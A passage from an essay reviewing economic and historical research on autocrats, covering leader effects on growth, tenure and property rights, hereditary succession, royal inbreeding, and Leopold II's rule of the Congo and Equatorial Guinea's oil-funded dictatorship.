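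The effect came from the autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. In democracies, a leader's death had no detectable effect on growth. The effect was especially strong among autocrats who ruled without political parties, and it disappeared where parties existed. Autocrats without a legislature also had a larger effect than those with one. These subgroups are small, but they are good evidence that who rules matters more when the ruler faces fewer constraints.

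The deaths don't show that autocrats are usually bad for growth. In the 2005 version of *Do Leaders Matter?*, growth rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 points after democrats died, a difference that is not statistically significant. Across all 57 deaths, the average change was almost exactly zero. An earlier draft with the same title, Jones and Olken (2003), reported that growth tended to improve substantially when an autocrat died, by 3 percentage points after the deaths of highly autocratic leaders. The 2005 abstract no longer includes this claim.

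If autocrats who die are no worse than their successors, who are often autocrats too, the average change in growth after their deaths should be near zero. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. In Taiwan, power passed from Chiang Kai-shek to his son in 1975 and growth barely changed. Perhaps neither man affected growth, or both affected it equally. Comparing growth before and after a ruler's death can reveal differences between successive rulers, but not whether both were good or both were bad.

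Jones and Olken also tested an idea they took from Acton, that power gradually makes rulers worse. If it did, growth should improve most after the deaths of those who had been in office longest. They found no such pattern, for autocrats or for leaders in general. This is evidence against the idea that power steadily worsens a ruler's economic policy, though a ruler could become crueller without further damaging growth.

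### Which leaders made a difference

Even if leaders matter, it is hard to tell which ones do. Easterly and Pennings estimated the effects on economic growth of 646 leaders who served for at least three years since 1950. They compared growth under each leader with growth elsewhere in the region in the same years, and with growth under the country's other leaders. They then shrank each estimate towards zero, by more if the leader's time in office was short or the country's growth was erratic. They could confidently distinguish the effect from zero for only 44 leaders, 26 with good effects and 18 with bad ones.

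| Leader | Average growth in office | Estimated effect of the leader | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seretse Khama, Botswana | 9.6% | +3.3 points | 1.3 to 5.2 |
| Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore | 6.3% | +2.1 points | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| Dwight Eisenhower, United States | 1.2% | −1.3 points | −2.4 to −0.3 |
| Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire | −3.2% | −2.0 points | −3.6 to −0.3 |
| Raoul Cédras, Haiti | −9.9% | −3.5 points | −5.7 to −1.4 |

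Some of these estimates are weak evidence of a leader's competence. Eisenhower scores badly partly because western Europe was growing so fast in the 1950s. Cédras, a general, overthrew Haiti's elected president in 1991, and foreign governments responded with trade sanctions that crippled the economy.

Autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among the 44 leaders with a measurable effect. Countries that were not established democracies supplied 73% of all the leaders but only 64% of those 44. This doesn't contradict Jones and Olken, because Easterly and Pennings also estimate that leaders' effects vary somewhat more in autocracies. Growth there is about twice as erratic from year to year, so a leader's effect is harder to detect.

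The comparison is also rough, because it classifies countries by their average score over several decades. It groups Ferenc Gyurcsány, an elected prime minister of Hungary, with the autocrats. It also puts Khama, the most successful leader of all, in that group, although *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen, 2018) places Botswana among the relatively democratic countries.

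Some aid officials have justified supporting repressive rulers by arguing that these rulers deliver growth. Easterly and Pennings object that this policy requires knowing which rulers are good for growth, and for 93% of leaders we can't tell from the data.

### How often autocrats do well

Rizio and Skali tried to count successful autocrats, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They called an autocrat "growth-positive" if growth during his rule was significantly above a common benchmark, and "growth-negative" if it was significantly below. They reasoned that luck alone would put 2.5% of autocrats in each group. Of 661 autocrats, 3.3% were growth-positive, which is not significantly above 2.5%, and 6.8% were growth-negative, which is significantly above it. The pattern held in dozens of variations of the analysis, including some that covered only longer reigns or allowed nine years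 for policies to take effect.

They also looked for autocrats who spent unusually large amounts on health or education, since the benefits of that spending might appear only later. High spenders were about as common as expected by chance. Low spenders were more common than that, though the evidence was weaker for health.

The 2.5% figure assumes that autocrats are average apart from luck, but growth under autocrats was about 0.8 points below the benchmark. If every autocrat had this disadvantage and ruled for nine years, the average in the data, and luck had a standard deviation of 5 points a year, about 7% would look growth-negative and fewer than 1% growth-positive. So the large number of failures could reflect slightly slower growth under autocrats in general, without any exceptionally bad rulers. The 3.3% who succeeded would then be more than luck predicts. But some of them probably ruled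 countries with very erratic growth, and the test treats luck as equally large everywhere.

Rizio and Skali then asked whether growth changed when these autocrats took power. For the successful ones they found no significant change, and they conclude that these rulers were mostly "riding the wave" of earlier growth. The evidence for this is weak. They estimate that growth was 2.8 to 6.1 percentage points a year higher under these rulers, with standard errors of about 3 to 5 points, so they could easily have missed a large improvement.

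When the growth-negative autocrats took power, growth fell by an estimated 6.5 to 9.6 percentage points, and nearly all versions of this result were statistically significant. Some of the fall is due to selection, because Rizio and Skali chose these rulers for low growth in office. Choosing the successful rulers for high growth should likewise have exaggerated any improvement under them.

None of this evidence can distinguish benevolent autocrats from selfish ones who happened to gain from growth, so any count of successful autocrats will tend to overstate how many were benevolent.

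### A wider spread

Knutsen compared growth by decade in autocracies and democracies, using data on more than 180 countries going back as far as 1789. The standard deviation of growth was 3.2 percentage points in autocracies and 2.1 in democracies. In the worst 5% of autocratic decades, the economy shrank by at least 2.7% a year, which adds up to a loss of about a quarter over ten years. The equivalent figure for democracies was 0.5% a year, or about 5% over the decade.

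These differences can last much longer than a decade. Among the more autocratic countries, annual growth in income per person between 1950 and 2000 ranged from about −2% in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo to almost 6% in Taiwan. Over fifty years, those rates would reduce the average Congolese income to little more than a third of its starting level and raise the average Taiwanese income about eighteenfold. None of the more democratic countries became poorer over that period.

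As with personalist rule, some of this spread may be due to the countries rather than their rulers. When Knutsen compared countries with themselves over time, the link between autocracy and erratic growth weakened, and it was no longer significant on the simplest measure of democracy.

He also looked for features that distinguish the faster-growing autocracies. Those with well-organized parties tended to grow faster, as did those whose officials followed rules impartially. But autocracies whose legislatures could restrain the executive did not grow faster, and may have grown slightly more slowly. In historical data up to 1920, autocracies with larger support coalitions did not grow faster either, contrary to what selectorate theory predicts.

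### When insiders can remove a bad ruler

*Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) offers an explanation for the successes that doesn't depend on a benevolent ruler. In its model, some leaders always govern well, while others would rather take bribes. A small group of insiders can dismiss the leader, but doing so may give a rival group the chance to take power.

Suppose the insiders' privileges are worth 100 to them and the better policy they expect from a new leader is worth 20. If dismissing the old leader carries a 10% risk of losing power, the expected loss is 10, so they dismiss him. If the risk is 50%, the expected loss is 50, so they keep him. A corrupt leader can work this out, so he has a reason to govern well only in the first case.

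The model explains how a ruler like Mobutu could last for decades while his country became poorer: insiders whose positions depend on one man won't risk removing him. It also predicts that larger privileges protect bad leaders, because insiders have more to lose. Consistent with this, Besley and Kudamatsu find that oil-exporting autocracies were less likely to achieve fast growth when oil prices were high. In the model, a corrupt leader who could freely repress his own insiders would never have to behave well.

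Gilli and Li (2021) add that a bad dictator has a reason to imitate a good one only while insiders are unsure which kind they have, because once they are certain, he can't improve his reputation.

To test their theory, Besley and Kudamatsu listed autocratic regimes that did unusually well on at least two of growth, health and education, and examined five of them. Brazil's military regime of 1965–74 fits the theory well. The officers chose a successor whom President Castelo Branco had tried to block, partly because they disliked Castelo Branco's economic policies, and the military stayed in power. China after Mao and communist Romania before 1977 also fit. Franco's Spain and South Korea in the 1970s don't, so an autocracy can do well even when its leader can't be removed.

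### Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping

Defenders of benevolent autocracy often cite Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, and Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms after Mao. Their economic records are impressive, but it is less clear that either was unconstrained.

Lee had to win elections, and in 1961 a split in his party nearly cost him his majority. His domestic opponents became much weaker after that. His government detained some without trial, he sued others for libel, and from 1968 his party held every seat in parliament for more than a decade. But Singapore, a small port with almost no natural resources, relied heavily on foreign trade and investment. Foreign companies that feared confiscation could have built their factories elsewhere. Lee therefore had a strong reason to protect property whether he was benevolent or not, and we don't know how he would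 have governed without that reason.

Deng was one of several powerful veterans of the revolution. Mao's immediate successor, Hua Guofeng, gradually lost power because members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee of about 20 people, disliked his attempts to continue Mao's policies. The Politburo later removed two of the party's general secretaries, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. Besley and Kudamatsu admit it is hard to tell whether the Politburo disciplined Deng himself, since he never formally held the top post. But Deng couldn't simply give orders, because more conservative leaders slowed his reforms after 1989, and at 87 he toured southern China to win support for restarting them.

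Deng is therefore better evidence for institutionalized autocracy than for unconstrained rule. Mao, who purged colleagues when they challenged him, came closer to being unconstrained.

Deng's case also shows the limits of estimating a leader's effect. He ranks only 186th on Easterly and Pennings' list, and his estimated effect is not significantly different from zero. China's growth was very erratic, and it was high under most of its other leaders. Some of the growth under his successors may have been Deng's doing, in which case his lasting success lowers his estimated effect. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their approach underestimates leaders who permanently changed their countries.

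### When a bad ruler can't be replaced

A wide spread in the quality of rulers is much less dangerous if a country can get rid of the bad ones. Suppose half of all potential rulers would grow the economy by 6% a year and the other half would shrink it by 2%. If a country has to keep its first ruler for 20 years, it has a 50% chance of ending up poorer than it began. If it can replace a bad ruler every five years with someone picked at random, the chance falls to 12.5%. The average result improves too, because the country keeps a good ruler once it finds one.

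This example assumes that people can recognize a bad ruler after five years, which Easterly and Pennings show is usually difficult. A country might dismiss a good ruler because of a drought. But a famine is obvious without advanced statistics, and avoiding the worst outcomes requires only that someone can see such a disaster and act. Replacing Mao in 1960 would not have required knowing who would be best for growth.

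Growth is also a poor measure of how rulers treat people. Emílio Médici, who led Brazil from 1969 to 1974, ranks eighth among Easterly and Pennings' most successful leaders, but his government tortured its opponents. Besley and Kudamatsu's list of successful autocracies includes Chile in the first eight years after Pinochet's coup, when his security forces murdered thousands of people. Autocrats may even exaggerate their growth figures. Easterly and Pennings cite research by Martinez, who compared official figures with the brightness of countries at night and found that autocracies systematically overstate their growth.

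Broader measures help only partly. Besley and Kudamatsu compared each country's life expectancy and school enrolment with those of countries at similar incomes. By that standard, China did even better under Mao than after his death, despite the famine of the Great Leap Forward.

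## Long reigns, hereditary succession and time horizons

Autocrats' results may vary so much partly because some expect to rule for decades and others may not last the year. Olson predicted that rulers who expect to last would protect property and that the rest would seize it. Researchers can't observe a ruler's expectations directly, so they use substitutes such as how long he has already ruled, how old he is, and whether he inherited his position.

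### Years in power and property rights

Clague, Keefer, Olson and colleagues (1996) argue in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* that how long an autocrat has ruled is a fair guide to how much longer he will rule. Officers obey him mainly because each expects the others to obey, and years of obedience strengthen that expectation. In data for 1948–82, autocrats had a 32% chance of facing a coup attempt in their first year, 20% in their second, and less than 10% in most years after their sixth. In the earlier example of the merchant's warehouse, a ruler gains by seizing the property if his chance of surviving each year is below about 91%, so a new autocrat would probably seize it, while one who had ruled for a decade might not.

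The team measured the security of property in six ways. One was the share of a country's money that people hold in banks rather than as cash, since people who fear confiscation prefer cash. The others were two risk ratings sold to foreign investors, bankers' ratings of the government's credit, inflation, and the gap between official and black-market exchange rates.

Autocrats who had ruled for longer did better on all six measures, although only three of the differences were statistically significant. In comparisons of each country with itself over time, five of the six measures improved significantly as an autocrat's tenure lengthened, but only one did for elected leaders. The link between tenure and these measures was stronger for autocrats with no effective legislature than for those with a partly effective one. This pattern fits Olson's theory, because courts in an established democracy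 protect property whoever is in power, while under an autocrat the safety of property depends on his own interests.

Even so, secure autocrats were not usually as good for property as secure democracies. In the team's estimates, democracies that have lasted 25 years did better than autocrats who have ruled for 25 years on four of the six measures.

### When survivors differ from the overthrown

Such comparisons can mislead if the autocrats who survive were different from the start. Suppose 100 skilled autocrats each have a 5% chance of falling in any year, and 100 clumsy ones each have a 30% chance. The average risk in the first year is 17.5%. After five years, about 77 skilled rulers and 17 clumsy ones remain, and the average risk has dropped to about 9.5%, although no ruler's own risk has changed. If skilled rulers also manage the economy better, property will look safer under long-serving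 autocrats even though no ruler has improved with time in power.

The same process can produce the opposite result. If the rulers who survive are those most willing to plunder the country to pay their guards, long reigns will be associated with insecure property, again even though time in power hasn't changed how any ruler behaves.

Clague and colleagues tried to test whether long-lasting rulers were simply better from the beginning by including each autocrat's eventual total time in power in their analysis. If they were, two rulers who will both last 20 years should protect property equally well, even if one is in his third year and the other in his fifteenth. In the data, more years in power so far still went with safer property on five of the six measures, and total tenure made no significant difference. However, total tenure is only a rough stand-in for skill, because capable leaders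 sometimes fall early.

Causation could also run the other way, if protecting property helps an autocrat stay in power. The team doubts this because elected leaders depend more on public approval, so the link should then be at least as strong for them, but it was weaker.

### What autocrats do with foreign aid

Joseph Wright, who helped develop the regime labels and the index of personal power, argues in *To invest or insure?* (2008) that a dictator who expects to last has a reason to invest foreign aid in public goods. One who expects challengers will spend state money on repression and on paying off opponents, and build up a private fortune in case he falls. Using data on dictatorships in 71 developing countries from 1961 to 2001, Wright found that aid was associated with growth under dictators with long time horizons and with economic decline under those with short ones.

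Kilby and Kline (2012) reran this analysis in a reply, also titled *To Invest or Insure?*, and found that the benefit of aid under secure dictators depended on two observations for Jordan. Without them, aid had no effect on growth under secure dictators but still harmed it under insecure ones. Security may therefore stop a ruler from wasting money without leading him to spend it well.

### Why long reigns may end badly

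Studies of economic growth are less favourable to long tenure. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, used data on 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. They estimate that each extra year a ruler stays in office lowers annual growth by about 0.13 percentage points. After 20 years, annual growth would be about 2.6 points lower, enough to turn healthy growth into stagnation.

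The effect did not appear in oil-producing countries, where oil prices drive much of the economy, or in countries with a long history of statehood, such as Egypt and Ethiopia. It was strongest in single-party regimes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that ruling parties restrain their leaders, unless many of these parties had already come under their leaders' control.

Papaioannou and van Zanden originally suggested two explanations, that an ageing ruler might have less reason to care about the future or that his subordinates might have stopped telling him the truth. *The dictator effect* (2014), the published version, keeps the second explanation but pairs it with a change in the ruler's personality caused by his long success. The growth figures fit any of these explanations. The difference matters because a ruler who was certain of his future would still be vulnerable to flattery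 and to changes in his character.

The finding also fits poorly with Jones and Olken's study of leaders who died in office. They found no sign that growth improved most after the deaths of those who had ruled longest. Their study covered the whole world but only 57 deaths, so it could have missed an effect found mainly in young states.

The results for property and growth are easier to reconcile. Clague's team used the logarithm of an autocrat's tenure, so the step from two years to ten counts as much as the step from ten to fifty. Their findings therefore mostly reflect the difference between new autocrats and established ones. Papaioannou and van Zanden gave every year equal weight. Both results could be right if rulers become less predatory as they consolidate power and then govern worse as the decades pass. Papaioannou and van Zanden suspect such a cycle, but their method couldn't detect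 an improvement followed by a decline.

Age may matter separately from tenure. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2011), in *No Country for Old Men*, model a dictator who decides how fast to use up the economy's resources. If he becomes more likely to die or lose power, he has less reason to save for later, and growth falls. They tested this on dictators from 116 countries and found that growth slowed as dictators aged.

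Jong-A-Pin and Mierau compared each dictator with his own record at other ages, which removes any lasting difference between rulers who survive and rulers who don't. But age and tenure both rise by one every year, so ageing is hard to separate from the other effects of long rule. They report that their result holds when they take tenure into account.

Clague's team had expected age to matter less. They point out that even an 80-year-old American man can expect to live more than five years, and that a coup is usually the greater danger. They add that a frightened ruler can spend almost any sum on preventing a coup, but can usefully spend only so much on postponing a natural death. An old dictator who faces no threat might therefore neglect his country's future without plundering its wealth.

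### Heirs who can afford to wait

Olson hoped that hereditary succession would lengthen a king's time horizon, but naming an heir creates its own danger, known as the crown-prince problem.

Without an heir, a ruler's supporters don't know who will reward them when he dies, so they have a reason to choose a new patron early. A named heir reassures them, but he also gains more than anyone else from the ruler's death, and ambitious courtiers will start to gather around him. If the heir is tired of waiting, they may help him remove the ruler.

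Under primogeniture, the eldest child inherits, which in most European kingdoms meant the eldest son. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) credits the economist Gordon Tullock with the theory that both kings and nobles preferred this rule because it brought stability. One reason is the heir's age. Suppose a king of 45 will live another 20 years. A brother of 43 would be 63 before he inherited, and might well die first, so he is tempted to seize the throne now. A son of 15 would inherit at 35, so he can wait.

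The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell tested this theory in 2014 with data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed far fewer monarchs in states that practised primogeniture than in states where brothers inherited or nobles elected the monarch. Strong dynasties may have found it easier to impose primogeniture, which would account for part of the difference.

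Primogeniture also depends on having a son. Acharya and Lee, in *Path Dependence in European Development*, argue that a shortage of male heirs led to wars of succession, which destroyed existing state institutions. Ruling families and local elites who expected such a war may also have put less effort into building a strong state.

The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who ruled between 600 and 1800 and found that about 15% were murdered, or roughly one for every hundred years of rule. The murder rate fell over those centuries as primogeniture spread, though governments were also becoming stronger in other ways.

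Settled succession may have made rulers better for the economy too. As Ottinger and Voigtländer recount, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) found, in data from 1875 onwards, that where constraints on the leader were weak, economies grew faster under hereditary leaders than under others. Besley and Reynal-Querol attribute this to longer time horizons. But heirs also don't have to fight for power, so a selection effect would produce the same result, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

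### Ottoman princes

For much of the Ottoman Empire's history, sultans killed rival heirs. The empire had no fixed order of succession, so a dead sultan's sons competed for the throne. A law attributed to Mehmed II, who conquered Constantinople in 1453, allowed the winner to execute his brothers for the sake of public order. Mehmed III had 19 brothers strangled when he took power in 1595.

Open competition also set fathers against sons. Selim I forced his father, Bayezid II, to give up the throne in 1512. Suleiman the Magnificent, Selim's son, had his own son Mustafa strangled in 1553 because he suspected him of planning a revolt.

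Ahmed I spared his brother after becoming sultan in 1603. Over the following decades, the dynasty gradually shifted to confining its princes in the palace and giving the throne to the oldest, though Murad IV still had three of his brothers killed in the 1630s. Confinement left princes badly prepared to govern. Suleiman II had spent about 40 years shut away when he became sultan in 1687.

Sultans killed their brothers much less often under the new rules of succession, but they did not become more secure. Soldiers who disliked a sultan could now find an adult replacement in the palace, and seven of the ten reigns that began between 1617 and 1703 ended in deposition. The drop in killings within the same family suggests that the earlier killings had a lot to do with the old rules.

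### Inbreeding as a natural experiment

Hereditary kings are useful to researchers because nobody chose them for their ambition or talent. Ottinger and Voigtländer used them to find out how much a ruler's ability matters, and whether it matters less when a parliament can restrain him.

"History's Masters" builds on the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1913 graded the intellect of European monarchs from historians' accounts. Across 339 reigns in 13 states, from around 1000 to 1800, he rated 123 rulers as capable, 128 as incapable and 88 as neither. He also graded how each state fared, based on factors such as its finances, army, trade, law and order, and the condition of the people. States did much better under capable rulers, but hindsight may have influenced the grades, so the comparison can't show that the rulers' ability was the cause.

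Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding in royal families as a source of chance differences in kings' ability. People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. If the parents are related, both copies may come from the same ancestor, which makes inherited disorders more likely and tends to reduce intelligence. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that both copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for children of first cousins, 12.5% for those of an uncle and niece, and 25% for those of a brother and sister.

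Carlos II of Spain, who reigned from 1665 to 1700, had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36%. Half of this came from his parents being uncle and niece, and the rest from generations of marriage between Habsburg relatives. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under his rule. Carlos III, who became king of Spain in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%. Woods called him enlightened and efficient, and Spain prospered.

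Two stories prove little, so Ottinger and Voigtländer compared 238 monarchs with others from the same state. The table shows the estimated effects of an increase of one standard deviation:

| Outcome during the reign | More inbred ruler | More able ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Woods's grade for the state | −0.25 standard deviations | +0.8 standard deviations |
| Territory | −5% | +16% |
| Urban population | −4% | +14% |

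The estimate of ability's effect comes from the effects of inbreeding. A ruler who was one standard deviation more inbred was about 0.29 standard deviations less able, and the state's territory shrank by 4.7%. If the lower ability caused the whole loss, a full standard deviation of ability changes territory by 4.7% divided by 0.29, or about 16%.

This calculation assumes that inbreeding affected states only by making rulers less able. It would fail if, for example, dynasties in trouble tended to marry their cousins, because those troubles might have continued into the next reign. Royal families did not know that inbreeding was harmful, and Woods believed that marriage among successful dynasties produced better kings. Ottinger and Voigtländer also repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from generations before the parents, which the parents' marriage plans could hardly explain,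 and found similar results.

Capable kings improved public finances, law and order, and living conditions. They fought fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles. But cities inside a state's existing borders grew no faster under them. Their states gained urban population by acquiring land that already had cities, so some of their measured success was a loss for neighbouring states.

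### Kings with parliaments

To see whether institutions reduced these effects, Ottinger and Voigtländer scored the constraints on each monarch on Polity's seven-point scale. They averaged the scores from five to ten years before each reign, so that a monarch's own successes or failures could not affect the score.

When constraints were weak, a ruler who was one standard deviation more able expanded the state's territory by about 14% and its urban population by about 16%. When constraints were substantial, the ruler's ability made no detectable difference. In England, for example, the link between the monarch's ability and the state's performance disappeared after 1600, as Parliament grew stronger. Parliament's rise was interrupted in 1629, when Charles I dissolved it and governed without it for years, which lowered England's score for constraints on the ruler from 5 to 1.

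The estimates for constrained rulers are much less reliable than those for unconstrained ones. Taken literally, they imply that a constrained king's state gained about 4% more territory if he was one standard deviation more inbred. Inbreeding is unlikely to have helped, so these figures probably include the effects of something else. The general pattern still agrees with Jones and Olken's finding that individual leaders matter most where nobody can check them.

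Parliaments seem to have both protected states from incapable kings and limited what capable ones could do. For a hereditary monarchy this was probably a good trade-off, because Woods rated slightly more rulers incapable than capable, and a country had no regular way to replace a bad one.

### Kinder or only more patient

A secure hold on power seems to make autocrats more patient. Established autocrats are less likely to seize property, and those who expect to stay in power waste less foreign aid. A selfish ruler who wants more to tax later would behave the same way, so neither result is evidence of kindness.

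A ruler can also protect investors while brutalizing other people. Francisco Franco of Spain and Hastings Banda of Malawi were among the longest-serving autocrats in Clague's data, and both jailed and killed opponents. Revolutionary leaders began many of their mass killings after a decade or more in power. Woods tried to grade kings' intellect without regard to their morals, so the inbreeding study measures the effects of competence and can't show whether secure kings were more humane.

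The best evidence that security makes rulers kinder is still Møller and Skaaning's finding that violence is low in modern monarchies, but tradition might explain this equally well. I conclude that security makes rulers more patient, at least for a while, and that its effect on their kindness is unknown.

Even the safest kings and dictators in these studies grew old and fell ill, and most had a relative or general who stood to gain from their death.

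## Rulers who did not depend on their subjects

Even a secure king usually needed his subjects to grow food, pay taxes and fight. A few rulers came closer to not needing their subjects' consent, or even their work. Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo with hired soldiers. Rulers of oil states have lived on payments from foreign companies. Russian landowners had almost unlimited power over their serfs, although they lived on the serfs' labour. All of them still relied on somebody, such as foreign soldiers, investors or a government that backed them.

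### Leopold as a constitutional king

Leopold II became king of Belgium in 1865. From 1885 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory roughly 80 times the size of Belgium. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man ruled two countries at once under different rules. Selectorate theory predicts that Leopold would provide public goods where he needed broad support and enrich himself where he didn't.

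In Belgium, Leopold had to work with an elected parliament, though he could dismiss ministers and twice removed a cabinet because he disliked its policies. During his reign, workers gained the right to strike, the government built roads and railways partly to reduce unemployment, and an 1889 law banned employing children under 12. Bueno de Mesquita credits Leopold with promoting many of these reforms.

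The Belgian half of the comparison fits the theory less well than it seems. At the start of the reign only 137,000 people could vote, about 2% of the population, and most of the workers whom the 1889 law helped still had no vote when it passed. Violent strikes in 1886 had given the government another reason to act. Ministers and parliament also had a large part in these laws, so the laws are weak evidence of what Leopold wanted. He openly regretted that the constitution limited his power.

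### The rubber regime

The Congo lost money at first. Then the inflatable tyre, invented around 1890, created a huge demand for rubber, which grew wild in the Congo's forests. Leopold declared in 1891 and 1892 that the state owned all vacant land and everything that grew on it. He granted large rubber districts to two private companies, Abir and Anversoise. He was their majority shareholder, according to Lowes and Montero's *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*.

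Collecting wild rubber took little equipment or training, so a company's output depended mainly on how much work it could force people to do. One or two European agents at each post counted the adult men in the surrounding villages and set each man a quota of about 4 kg of dried rubber every two weeks. In one area, meeting the quota took around 10 days out of every 14. The agents earned more if their villages produced more.

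Each new post had 25 to 80 guards with rifles, and another 65 to 100 armed sentries lived in the villages. The companies usually recruited these men from other parts of the Congo, because outsiders were more willing to hurt the villagers. When a man fell short of his quota, sentries might whip him, hold his family hostage or kill him. They also imprisoned chiefs whose villages produced too little, and one post held 44 chiefs in July 1902.

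If a village resisted, the company could call in the Force Publique, Leopold's army of about 19,000 African soldiers under European officers. Officers who suspected soldiers of wasting ammunition demanded a severed hand for every bullet used. Soldiers also earned rewards for killing "rebels", so some mutilated ordinary villagers to increase their count. Many soldiers were victims of the system too. A missionary recorded one saying, "They kill us if we don't bring the rubber."

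Abir had a 30-year contract and Anversoise a 50-year one, yet their collectors had almost exhausted the natural rubber by 1905. An owner with an encompassing interest should have kept both the villagers and the rubber vines alive, but the agents gained nothing from vines they left for their successors. Leopold may have had little reason to preserve them either, because new plantations in Asia were about to lower the price of rubber.

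In November 1903 the government limited forced labour to 40 hours a month, or five eight-hour days. By comparison, a man who spent 10 days out of 14 on rubber was working about 21 days a month. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) finds that the limit had little practical effect. The state had few means of enforcing it, and officials in Brussels made clear that revenue should keep rising.

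### How many people died

Estimates of the fall in the Congo's population range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Nobody took a census until 1924, when the population was about 10 million. The highest estimate assumes that the population had halved by then, which implies that it was once 20 million. If it had fallen by a fifth instead, the loss would be 2.5 million.

The evidence for a fall of half comes largely from the rubber districts, where conditions were probably worst. Jan Vansina, a historian who had supported that figure, later concluded that it could not be applied to the whole country. He found that the Kuba, one of the Congo's peoples, grew until about 1900 and then declined by a quarter over the next two decades, mostly because of disease. In 2020 the demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson modelled several scenarios and concluded that a loss of one to five million people was possible,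 with the lower end the most plausible.

The fall in population also isn't a count of murders, because it includes children who were never born, and disease killed many more people than soldiers did. But the rubber regime made disease deadlier. Men in the forest could not clear new fields and sentries stole livestock, which left people hungry and more likely to die of sleeping sickness or smallpox. These diseases spread along the state's new transport routes. Roes notes that the population also fell sharply in some places that the major epidemics never reached.

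Leopold needed the Congolese as workers, so he had no reason to want them dead. Most of the deaths therefore look more like the result of indifference than intent, as do many of the deaths in Mao's famine. Leopold's policy was profitable, so he continued it even as it killed people.

### How Leopold lost the Congo

Many Congolese fought back but could not remove Leopold, who lost the Congo because of pressure from abroad. European traders complained that he had shut them out of the rubber business, and missionaries and former officials described the atrocities. E. D. Morel, a British campaigner, noticed that ships brought large quantities of rubber to Belgium but took back almost nothing except weapons, which suggested that nobody was paying the workers. The British consul Roger Casement reported on the abuses, and a commission that Leopold himself had appointed confirmed them in 1905. Belgium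 annexed the Congo in November 1908.

George Washington Williams, an American, had published an open letter about the abuses in 1890, so the campaign took 18 years. It could succeed because Leopold depended on other governments to recognize his claim and because the Belgian parliament could take over the territory. Bueno de Mesquita also argues that Leopold's supporters had less reason to stay loyal once they learned that he was dying and could not reward them for much longer.

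Removing the owner did not immediately end the violence. *After Red Rubber* examines incidents in one forested district between 1908 and 1914, including violence by a concession company, a ruthless military campaign and sexual abuse by an official. Elsewhere, the rubber regime had collapsed before 1908 because the vines were exhausted and the surviving villagers had rebelled.

Some of the harm has lasted for more than a century. Lowes and Montero compared people living just inside the old borders of Abir and Anversoise with people just outside. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the two groups should have been similar beforehand. People inside are now less educated, poorer and less healthy. Village chiefs there are 35 percentage points less likely to be elected, perhaps because the companies killed uncooperative chiefs and replaced them with men who would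 enforce the quotas.

### What the comparison leaves open

Leopold ruled both countries, so his personality alone can't explain why he treated Belgians and Congolese so differently. The limits on his power differed between the two countries, but so did other conditions. He lived among Belgians and never visited the Congo, and most Europeans of his time regarded Africans as inferior. The rubber boom also made forced labour extremely profitable in the Congo, whereas Belgian factories ran on wages.

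Bueno de Mesquita tries to rule out racism as the explanation for Leopold's conduct by comparing him with Mobutu, who was Congolese himself. Mobutu also relied on a small group of supporters, stole on an enormous scale, and presided over more torture than most African governments. The comparison is good evidence that a ruler can loot the Congo without being a racist, but weaker evidence that racism made no difference to the killing, because Bueno de Mesquita holds Leopold responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands. Racism could account for that gap, but so could the two rulers' sources of income, since Mobutu lived largely on copper and foreign aid and had no need to force millions of villagers into the forest.

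The neighbouring French Congo complicates the comparison further, because it copied Leopold's concession system even though France had an elected parliament. Bueno de Mesquita may be right that governments in Europe restrained other colonizers at least modestly, but the victims in the French Congo, like those in the settler colonies, had no vote.

Roes argues that Leopold's greed alone does not explain the violence, though he accepts that the colonial state did much to shape it. Slave raiders were active in the region before Leopold claimed it, his state was too weak to control its own agents, and its courts rarely punished Europeans for hurting Africans. A kinder owner who kept the quotas and the commissions might have overseen much of the same violence. But Leopold could have abolished both, and nobody in the Congo could have stopped him.

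### Oil before and after in Equatorial Guinea

Oil can fund a government while employing very few people, which is why some writers compare AI with oil wealth. Bueno de Mesquita argues that threatened rulers are especially likely to narrow their circle of supporters if they can raise money by selling resources instead of taxing people much more. A ruler without such income may have to share power instead.

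Equatorial Guinea, a small former Spanish colony in central Africa, has had two dictators, only the second of whom had oil. The first, Francisco Macías Nguema, ruled from independence in 1968 until 1979. His government killed an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 of the country's roughly 300,000 people, and about a third of the population fled. The economy depended on cocoa harvested by Nigerian migrant workers. Macías's men treated these workers so badly that Nigeria evacuated them. He then forced his own citizens to work on the plantations, and cocoa production collapsed.

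So Macías did depend on other people's labour, but this did not protect them. He destroyed his own source of income, which a stationary bandit should not do. He fell after he had several officers shot for asking for their unpaid wages. One of them was a brother of Teodoro Obiang, a nephew of Macías who commanded troops. Obiang overthrew him.

Obiang has ruled ever since. Foreign companies began producing large amounts of oil offshore in the 1990s, and for a time the country's income per head was among the highest in Africa. Little of it reached ordinary people. In *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017), Human Rights Watch reported that the government spent only 2% to 3% of its budget on health and education in the two years for which it had figures, 2008 and 2011. According to the US Justice Department, Obiang's son had an official salary of less than $100,000 a year but accumulated more than $300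 million in assets.

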